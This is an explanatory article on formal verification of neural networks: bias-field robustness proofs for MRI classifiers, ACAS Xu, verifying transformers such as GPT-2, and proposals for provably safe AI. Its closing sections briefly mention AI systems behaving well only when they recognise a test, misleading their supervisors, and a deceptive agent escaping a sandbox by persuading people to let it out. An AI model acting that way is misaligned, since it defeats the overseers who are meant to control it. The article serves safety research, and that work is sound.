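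| MRI | 1 | 97.7% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| MRI | 10 | 17.4% | 92.1% | 96.1% |
| MRI | 40 | 0.0% | 44.3% | 96.6% |

The abstract reports a gain of "up to 31%", meaning percentage points. With the best setting for each method, CIFAR-10 at ε = 40 gives 66.1% against 35.2%. The gain on MRI at the same radius is larger, at 52 points. The zeros for ordinary training mean only that no cases were proved robust by a single pass of bounds without splitting.

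Training for robustness to bias fields also reduced accuracy less than training for robustness to pixel noise. At ε = 40, symbolic training lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.8% to 97.4% on MRI. Each pass through the data took roughly nine times as long as in ordinary training for CIFAR-10 and nearly thirty times as long for MRI.

The paper does not state the unit of ε. If ε were literally 40, a pixel could be multiplied by 41, so the number must be scaled, probably as a percentage or in 255ths. Brightness could then vary across one image by up to about 40% or 16% of its original value. Either amount is large enough to matter for MRI, although the formula does not allow every pattern of that size.

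### Brightness shifts and geometric changes

More recent work applies general-purpose verifiers to other image changes that might occur in a clinic. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, compared independent pixel noise with a uniform brightness shift on small networks that classify chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, using images of only 28 × 28 pixels. For each setting, they ran two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, on 20 correctly classified images. On the convolutional X-ray network, the verifiers found 23 counterexamples in 80 runs with brightness shifts and one in 80 runs with pixel noise.

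They conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures, but the extra failures reflect the larger changes they allowed. The shifts were 5 and 10 grey levels, while most of the pixel noise was 1 or 3 levels and none exceeded 5. Every image that a uniform shift of 5 levels can produce also lies in the L∞ ball of radius 5, so at equal radius the noise must have at least as many real counterexamples. Being able to test larger changes is still a reason to use the brightness specification, since two exposures could plausibly differ by 10 levels and few verifiers could prove anything about independent noise of that size.

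Rotations and other geometric changes can also be described with only a few parameters. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) searched for the worst geometric change for 18 ImageNet classifiers. Their tool took a few seconds on average for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Networks with more parameters tended to be more robust.

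### What a bias field proof leaves out

As with pixel noise, every new scan would need its own proof. A hospital could run the verifier on each scan as it arrives, but nobody would know the correct diagnosis yet, so the proof could only show that the network's answer is stable.

The formula leaves out motion blur, noise, differences between scanner models and some bias fields. The variation is greatest when all 15 terms reinforce each other, which makes one corner brighter or darker than the opposite one. In head scans at high magnetic field strengths, the centre is often brighter than the edges. To produce that pattern, the terms must partly cancel, and the centre can then be at most 1.17 × ε/15, or about 0.08ε, brighter than all four corners. Even if ε = 40 means 40%, that is only about 3% of the original brightness. The result for the MRI network therefore does not cover a scan whose centre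 is 10% brighter than its corners. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) instead builds bias fields by drawing a smooth surface through scattered control points, which can produce a wider range of shapes.

A robustness proof also doesn't establish that the original label is correct. If a radiologist misread the scan and the network learned the same mistake, the verifier can still prove that the network gives that wrong label under every allowed bias field.

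Wider guarantees can even be harmful. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2020) altered images so that people saw a different class while the network kept its old answer. Some of these images lay within the radius at which the network was provably robust. The proof was correct, but the property it proved was wrong for these images, because the right answer had changed. This is unlikely at one or two grey levels, where people cannot see the change, but it could matter for the widest bias fields. If ε = 40 means 40%, the formula can reduce one corner of a scan to a fifth of its brightness, which might hide a faint lesion there.

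Verification researchers reply that even a narrow guarantee offers more than testing does, and results from the 2022 bias field benchmark support them. CGDTest, a testing tool that searched for counterexamples by gradient descent, returned "holds" for all 72 images, including the one for which VeriNet, α,β-CROWN and a third verifier each found a counterexample. VERAPAK, another search-based tool, made the same mistake. But a guarantee covers only the specified set of inputs, so a hospital that wants to know about motion blur or a new scanner will still learn more by testing the network on real scans.

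### Four specifications closer to the task

Some specifications describe a network's task more directly than image noise does. The best known concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks, with 300 hidden units each, to replace its large lookup table. Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The lowest of the five outputs determines the advice. Because each input has a physical meaning, engineers can write a rule for a whole region of flight states without starting from an example. One of the ten standard rules forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching head-on.

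A proof of the head-on rule covers every state in the region, but only one piece of advice at a time, so it cannot rule out a later collision. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move, so researchers have to analyse the network and the aircraft together, which is called closed-loop verification. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, and still found situations in which the networks steer the aircraft into a collision.

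When nobody can write a formula for a distortion, a second network can learn to produce it. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generative model takes a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers, and produces a sheared version of the digit. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network, and tries to prove that the classifier is right for every list of numbers within a set distance of a typical one. Such a proof does not cover real shears that the generator cannot reproduce. If the generator turns a 7 into something that people read as a 1, the specification has the fault that Tramèr and colleagues found. A reader can tell from the bias field formula which distortions it includes, but the distortions included here depend on how well the generator was trained.

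For controllers, a proof can cover a large region of states and the system's future behavior. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number, like an energy, that is lowest at the target. If one step of the controlled system lowers V from every state in the region V < c except the target, the system can never leave that region, and under mild further conditions it settles at the target. A verifier can check this condition because it only has to compare V before and after one step. The competition includes such a problem for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The verifier checks rings of states between two values of V, in a network that combines the controller, V and a model of the drone's motion.

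This is also closed-loop verification, and it comes closer to a claim about a physical system than any of the image proofs. The remaining gap is between the drone and its model, which is itself a small ReLU network trained to approximate the equations of motion. The guarantee applies to a real drone only if its motion is close enough to the model's predictions, and the proof cannot establish that.

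Specifications for text need another substitute for the L∞ ball because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount, as a pixel can. The safeNLP benchmark covers two classifiers, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and the other for medical queries. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways without changing its meaning, partly using a language model. They then used another model, Sentence-BERT, to convert each version into a list of numbers called an embedding, and found the smallest box containing the results. A proof shows that the classifier gives the intended answer at every point in this 30-dimensional box.

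The proof covers the classifier but not Sentence-BERT or the chatbot's reply. A user's new wording of the same question may fall outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply. A sentence with a different meaning may also fall inside the box, in which case the proof guarantees a wrong classification.

### Proofs as evidence for aviation regulators

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the whole aircraft is safe, and a proof about a network can serve as evidence for one part of that case. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much longer a part will last. Airlines could use such estimates to schedule repairs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the company said it took part because regulators require rigorous methods for safety-critical functions, and manufacturers must show that a network has no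 unintended behaviour.

The benchmark's properties resemble ordinary engineering requirements. One limits how far the estimate may move when some sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Another requires the estimate to move in only one direction as certain readings shift, so that, for example, a part showing more wear is never given a longer predicted life. A third requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs stay within theirs. The first two apply only around chosen data points, while the third covers a whole range of inputs.

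The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace examined this use in a report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), with a network of this kind as the example. A proof that more wear never lengthens the estimate could serve as evidence for a requirement on the maintenance system. The manufacturer would still need evidence that the sensors measure wear correctly, that the training data represent the parts in service, and that mechanics act on the estimate in time.

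## What formal verification could contribute to the safety of advanced AI

Henriksen's papers are about keeping neural networks accurate when their inputs are disturbed, and about repairing their mistakes. In his interview with STAI CDT, he lists ChatGPT among the applications of neural networks but does not discuss catastrophic risk or alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend). He takes no position in the papers or the interview on whether proofs could make advanced AI safe, so the arguments below come from other people.

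### Applying a VeriNet-style proof to a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into an embedding, passes the embeddings through its layers, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A VeriNet-style proof would start from a box around the embeddings of one prompt, carry bounds through the layers, and show that the intended next token remains the most probable throughout the box.

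Size is the most obvious obstacle. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, and the largest open models now have thousands of times as many. Verifiers often run out of GPU memory first. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) addresses this by splitting one verification problem across several processors. The type of layer also matters, and verifiers can prove some properties of the image classifier VGG16 even though it has more parameters than the smallest GPT-2.

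In a ReLU network the weights are fixed numbers. In an attention layer, the model computes weights from the text itself. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the score a_ij is the inner product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

s_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ exp(a_ik), summed over all tokens k.

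The query and key both depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound products of uncertain quantities. Suppose both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. The product x² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic bounds the two factors separately and gives a range of −1 to 1. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose more precise linear bounds for these products.

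Softmax causes a similar loss if the bounds ignore that the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. If each range is considered separately, the second weight could equal the first. But the lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

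Exponentials and products remain curved however finely a verifier divides their ranges. VeriNet's completeness argument therefore fails here, as it does for Sigmoid networks.

Because words cannot change by small amounts, a box around a prompt's embeddings consists almost entirely of points that match no text. The number of real alternatives is finite, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens allow about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) consider only synonyms of each word and enclose their embeddings in the smallest convex shape. Letting every word vary within its own shape covers all combinations of the listed synonyms, along with the meaningless points in between.

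A proof about the next token covers only one step, because the model then adds the chosen token to the text and runs again. If every input in the set leads to the same token, the verifier can append that token and continue to the next step. If two tokens remain possible at each step, a 500-token answer has 2^500 possible versions, a number with 151 digits. Chatbots also usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a realistic property would have to limit the probability of a bad answer instead of ruling out bad answers entirely.

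Even with faster verifiers, the problem of what to prove would remain. VeriNet requires properties to be written as linear inequalities on the network's outputs. "The token *yes* scores below the token *no*" can be written this way, but "the answer does not deceive the user" cannot, because the same sentence can be honest or deceptive depending on the facts, what the model has represented internally, and what the reader will conclude. A developer could attach a second network that scores answers for harm and prove that the score stays low, but the proof would not show that the score is accurate.

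### Results on GPT-2

Results on GPT-type models so far cover small models and modest properties. Duong, Le and Nguyen aim at larger models in *ZonoGPT* (September 2026). The paper is about an abstract domain for GPT models, which is a family of shapes that can enclose a network's internal values.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2's top next token stays the same when every number in the prompt's embeddings may change by up to 0.002. Their method keeps products such as x² as polynomials and replaces the stack of layers with a linear approximation around the prompt, plus an allowance for the approximation's error. It certified 45 of 50 samples when the top token was compared only with the rest of the top 20, and 20 of 50 when it was compared with the whole vocabulary. The table compares some of their results with the share of cases in which an attack search found no change in the top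 token, roughly the most any verifier could certify.

| Model | What must stay the same | Radius | Certified | Attack found no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Positive or negative label | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Next token, among the top 20 | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Most-attended token, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
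| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | Most-attended token, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

Each sample on GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes, for a property of its second layer only.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest change of token, so these boxes contain no text except the original prompt. Similarly, VeriNet's boxes below one grey level contained no other stored image.

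The next-token results are also weaker than a "safe" answer from VeriNet, because a certificate could be false if the true approximation error were larger than the estimate used. Zhang and colleagues estimated this error by sampling, then doubled the estimate for GPT-2. Their formula gives a guaranteed limit, but on a small test model that limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. They searched for attacks in 450 combinations of sample and radius and found no counterexample, which is good evidence that doubling was enough.

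When a set does contain other text, the model's answer can actually change within it. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a dictionary synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases, and no verifier can prove stability in those cases. The next token also shouldn't always stay the same. "A cup of" and "a mug of" can properly lead to different words, so an unchanged token is a poor substitute for an unchanged meaning.

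### Proofs about a model of the world

The best-known proposals for proving advanced AI safe focus more on the effects of the AI's actions than on the network's scores. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification within the world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below a limit.

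For an electricity grid, the world model could contain the equations for power flow and a range of possible demand, and the specification could limit voltages and currents. An AI too complex to analyse could then propose a control plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification. A simple checker would verify the proof, so nobody would have to understand the network that wrote the plan. If the proof passes, the plan goes ahead, and if not, a conventional controller takes over.

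Dalrymple and colleagues want this because tests only sample an AI's behaviour. A very capable system may meet situations that no tester tried, or behave well only when it recognises a test. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), describing such systems in the subtitle as the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is mathematically impossible, so a proof can constrain it. They expect AI to do the hard work of finding proofs, and they propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a valid proof. They also suggest converting what a network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

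Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. ARIA also planned to hold a competition and pay a dedicated team to develop AI for writing the models, specifications and proofs. It stopped the competition shortly before applications closed, because it had come to expect that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of these abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025).

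Nora Ammann now directs the programme. ARIA has moved it towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency is backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. The targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on Android devices. This is a narrower goal than guaranteeing what an AI does in the world at large.

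### Where supporters and critics part

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough to prove that an advanced AI is safe. Chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a prover could use. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and nobody has such data for a city or a human body. Engineers who verify conventional systems have worked within these limits for decades.

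In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker applies this to biology. Proving that a biological product is harmless would require an account of human DNA and RNA that science does not have, as well as quantum chemistry. The speaker calls this "wildly past the state of the art".

Supporters accept many of the individual objections but expect the limits of formal verification to ease. They argue that AI is becoming much better at mathematics and that more powerful adversaries will make the effort worthwhile. The first argument has held up, since AI now writes difficult proofs, but better proof-writing does not provide the missing measurements of the world.

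A stronger reply is that a world model can be incomplete if it is cautious. For example, it can give demand on the grid as a range and allow for every value in it. But if the model allows for too much, the verifier cannot prove that any useful action is safe, which is similar to the problem loose bounds cause in VeriNet.

A proof also cannot bound the chance that the model has left something out. In terms of probability,

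P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is adequate) + P(the model is inadequate).

Suppose a proof limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall limit is then just over 1%, and a better proof will hardly improve it. The model of computer memory usually used in proofs about programs has such an omission. It assumes that a memory cell keeps its value until the program changes it, but in the Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

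The other disagreement is over specification. A designer can sometimes avoid a hard specification by choosing a narrower one. For example, specifying that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything dangerous requires a theory of biology, but engineers know how to specify that it only makes sequences with a valid approval signature, because that is a property of its software and electronics. Whoever signs the approvals must then make the biological judgement. This can be an improvement because it closes off every other way of getting the machine to run, but the proof does not prevent bad approvals.

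No such substitute is in sight for manipulation, or for gradually misleading the people who supervise an AI. The harm in these cases comes from how words affect beliefs, and nobody has a formula for that effect or a model of people precise enough to apply one. The critics have the better case here, but the supporters have it for chips, software and some machines, which engineers built to a known design and can often model closely. ARIA's likely first fields, cybersecurity and microelectronics, are of this kind, although the agency gave the progress of AI, not the difficulty of modelling, as its reason for dropping its earlier plan.

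The FAR.AI speaker also objects that even a good method for building narrow verified tools would not protect anyone if developers keep building generally capable AI because it is more useful. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware is meant to prevent this by blocking unproved systems, but it would work only if governments or chip makers imposed it widely.

### Short proofs from a network's inner workings

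Another approach to verifying the network itself is to first work out which algorithm it has learned, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation of this kind to shorten a proof.

Their main example is a one-layer transformer that receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by trying them all. Each extra number in the list would multiply the work by 64. A shorter proof can use the explanation of how the model works, which is that it attends more to larger numbers, then copies the number that gets the most attention. The proof can check how strongly the attention favours the largest number and how reliably the model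 copies it, without going through every list.

The result is a lower limit on accuracy over all possible inputs. Few proofs about networks cover so much, and this one can because the task has a simple definition and a finite set of inputs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker limits, but proofs based on a more faithful explanation of the model gave stronger ones. The main obstacle to extending the method to larger models was small errors with no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these worst cases build up from one step to the next.

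*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to a model the size of GPT-2, modified to make it easier to check. The changes include replacing softmax with a simpler function, sparsemax, and removing all 25 normalisation steps, which hardly affected the model's performance. The part of the network that chooses the right closing quotation mark consisted of three connections. A solver proved four properties of this circuit on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, including that its connections are necessary and that small changes to the last internal vector do not change its answer.

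Running the model on 1,280 prompts would be enough to check its answers, so what the solver adds is a proof about how the circuit produces them. The method may not extend easily to other behaviours. Matching brackets requires much the same algorithm as matching quotation marks, yet the exact circuit for one bracket task kept all 144 attention heads.

Proofs can also test whether an explanation holds beyond the example it came from. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues examined both on 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice. At a radius of 0.0005, they proved that the token one head attends to most stays the same in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one. These first-layer bounds do not depend on the sampled error estimate. They guarantee only where a head's attention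 goes within a tiny box, not what the model will do.

Safety auditors would like to read a model's internal features directly, for instance to detect that a request is about growing a pathogen. Many such readings come from a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model. In one example from Ladner and Althoff, a small rewording changed the leading features from cultivating a pathogen to workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let the request through.

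They used a verifier to bound how far the imitation can differ from GPT-2, one layer at a time. Training the imitation with the verifier in mind lowered that bound by about 90% at one layer. Even so, they could prove survival under the allowed changes for only two or three of the top 20 features. The sets of internal values they checked are also too small, by a factor of about five at that layer, to join the layers into one proof about the whole model. Even a faithful imitation may have no feature for the danger an auditor is looking for.

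### Proving the software around the model

Ordinary software is much easier to verify than a neural network, because programmers write it in steps that each have a purpose. For example, a loop that adds up a list of n numbers can start at position i = 0, increase i by 1 each time, and stop when i reaches n. Every time the program reads the list, i is at least 0 and less than n, so the program never reads outside the list, however long the list is. No comparable proof is known for the millions of weights in an image classifier.

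Such proofs have been rare because they take experts so long. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI will make proofs cheaper to produce, and that language models are unusually well suited to writing them. If a model produces an invalid proof, a small checking program will reject it and the model can try again.

Each proof covers only the property in its specification. If an AI proves that single-threaded programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, the proof does not cover multithreaded programs or larger inputs. It also does not show that the programs compute the right answers.

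A person still has to read the specification, because an AI that writes the program, the specification and the proof could produce a valid proof of something nobody needed. For example, if a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

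Formal verification could help most directly by checking the software that confines an AI model. Developers often run an AI agent in a sandbox, which limits the files it can open and the computers it can contact. A proof could show that no sequence of commands gets the agent past those limits, assuming the hardware behaves as specified in the proof. It would hold even for a deceptive agent, because it relies on the sandbox's code rather than the agent's honesty. But the agent could still write to people it is allowed to contact and persuade them to let it out.
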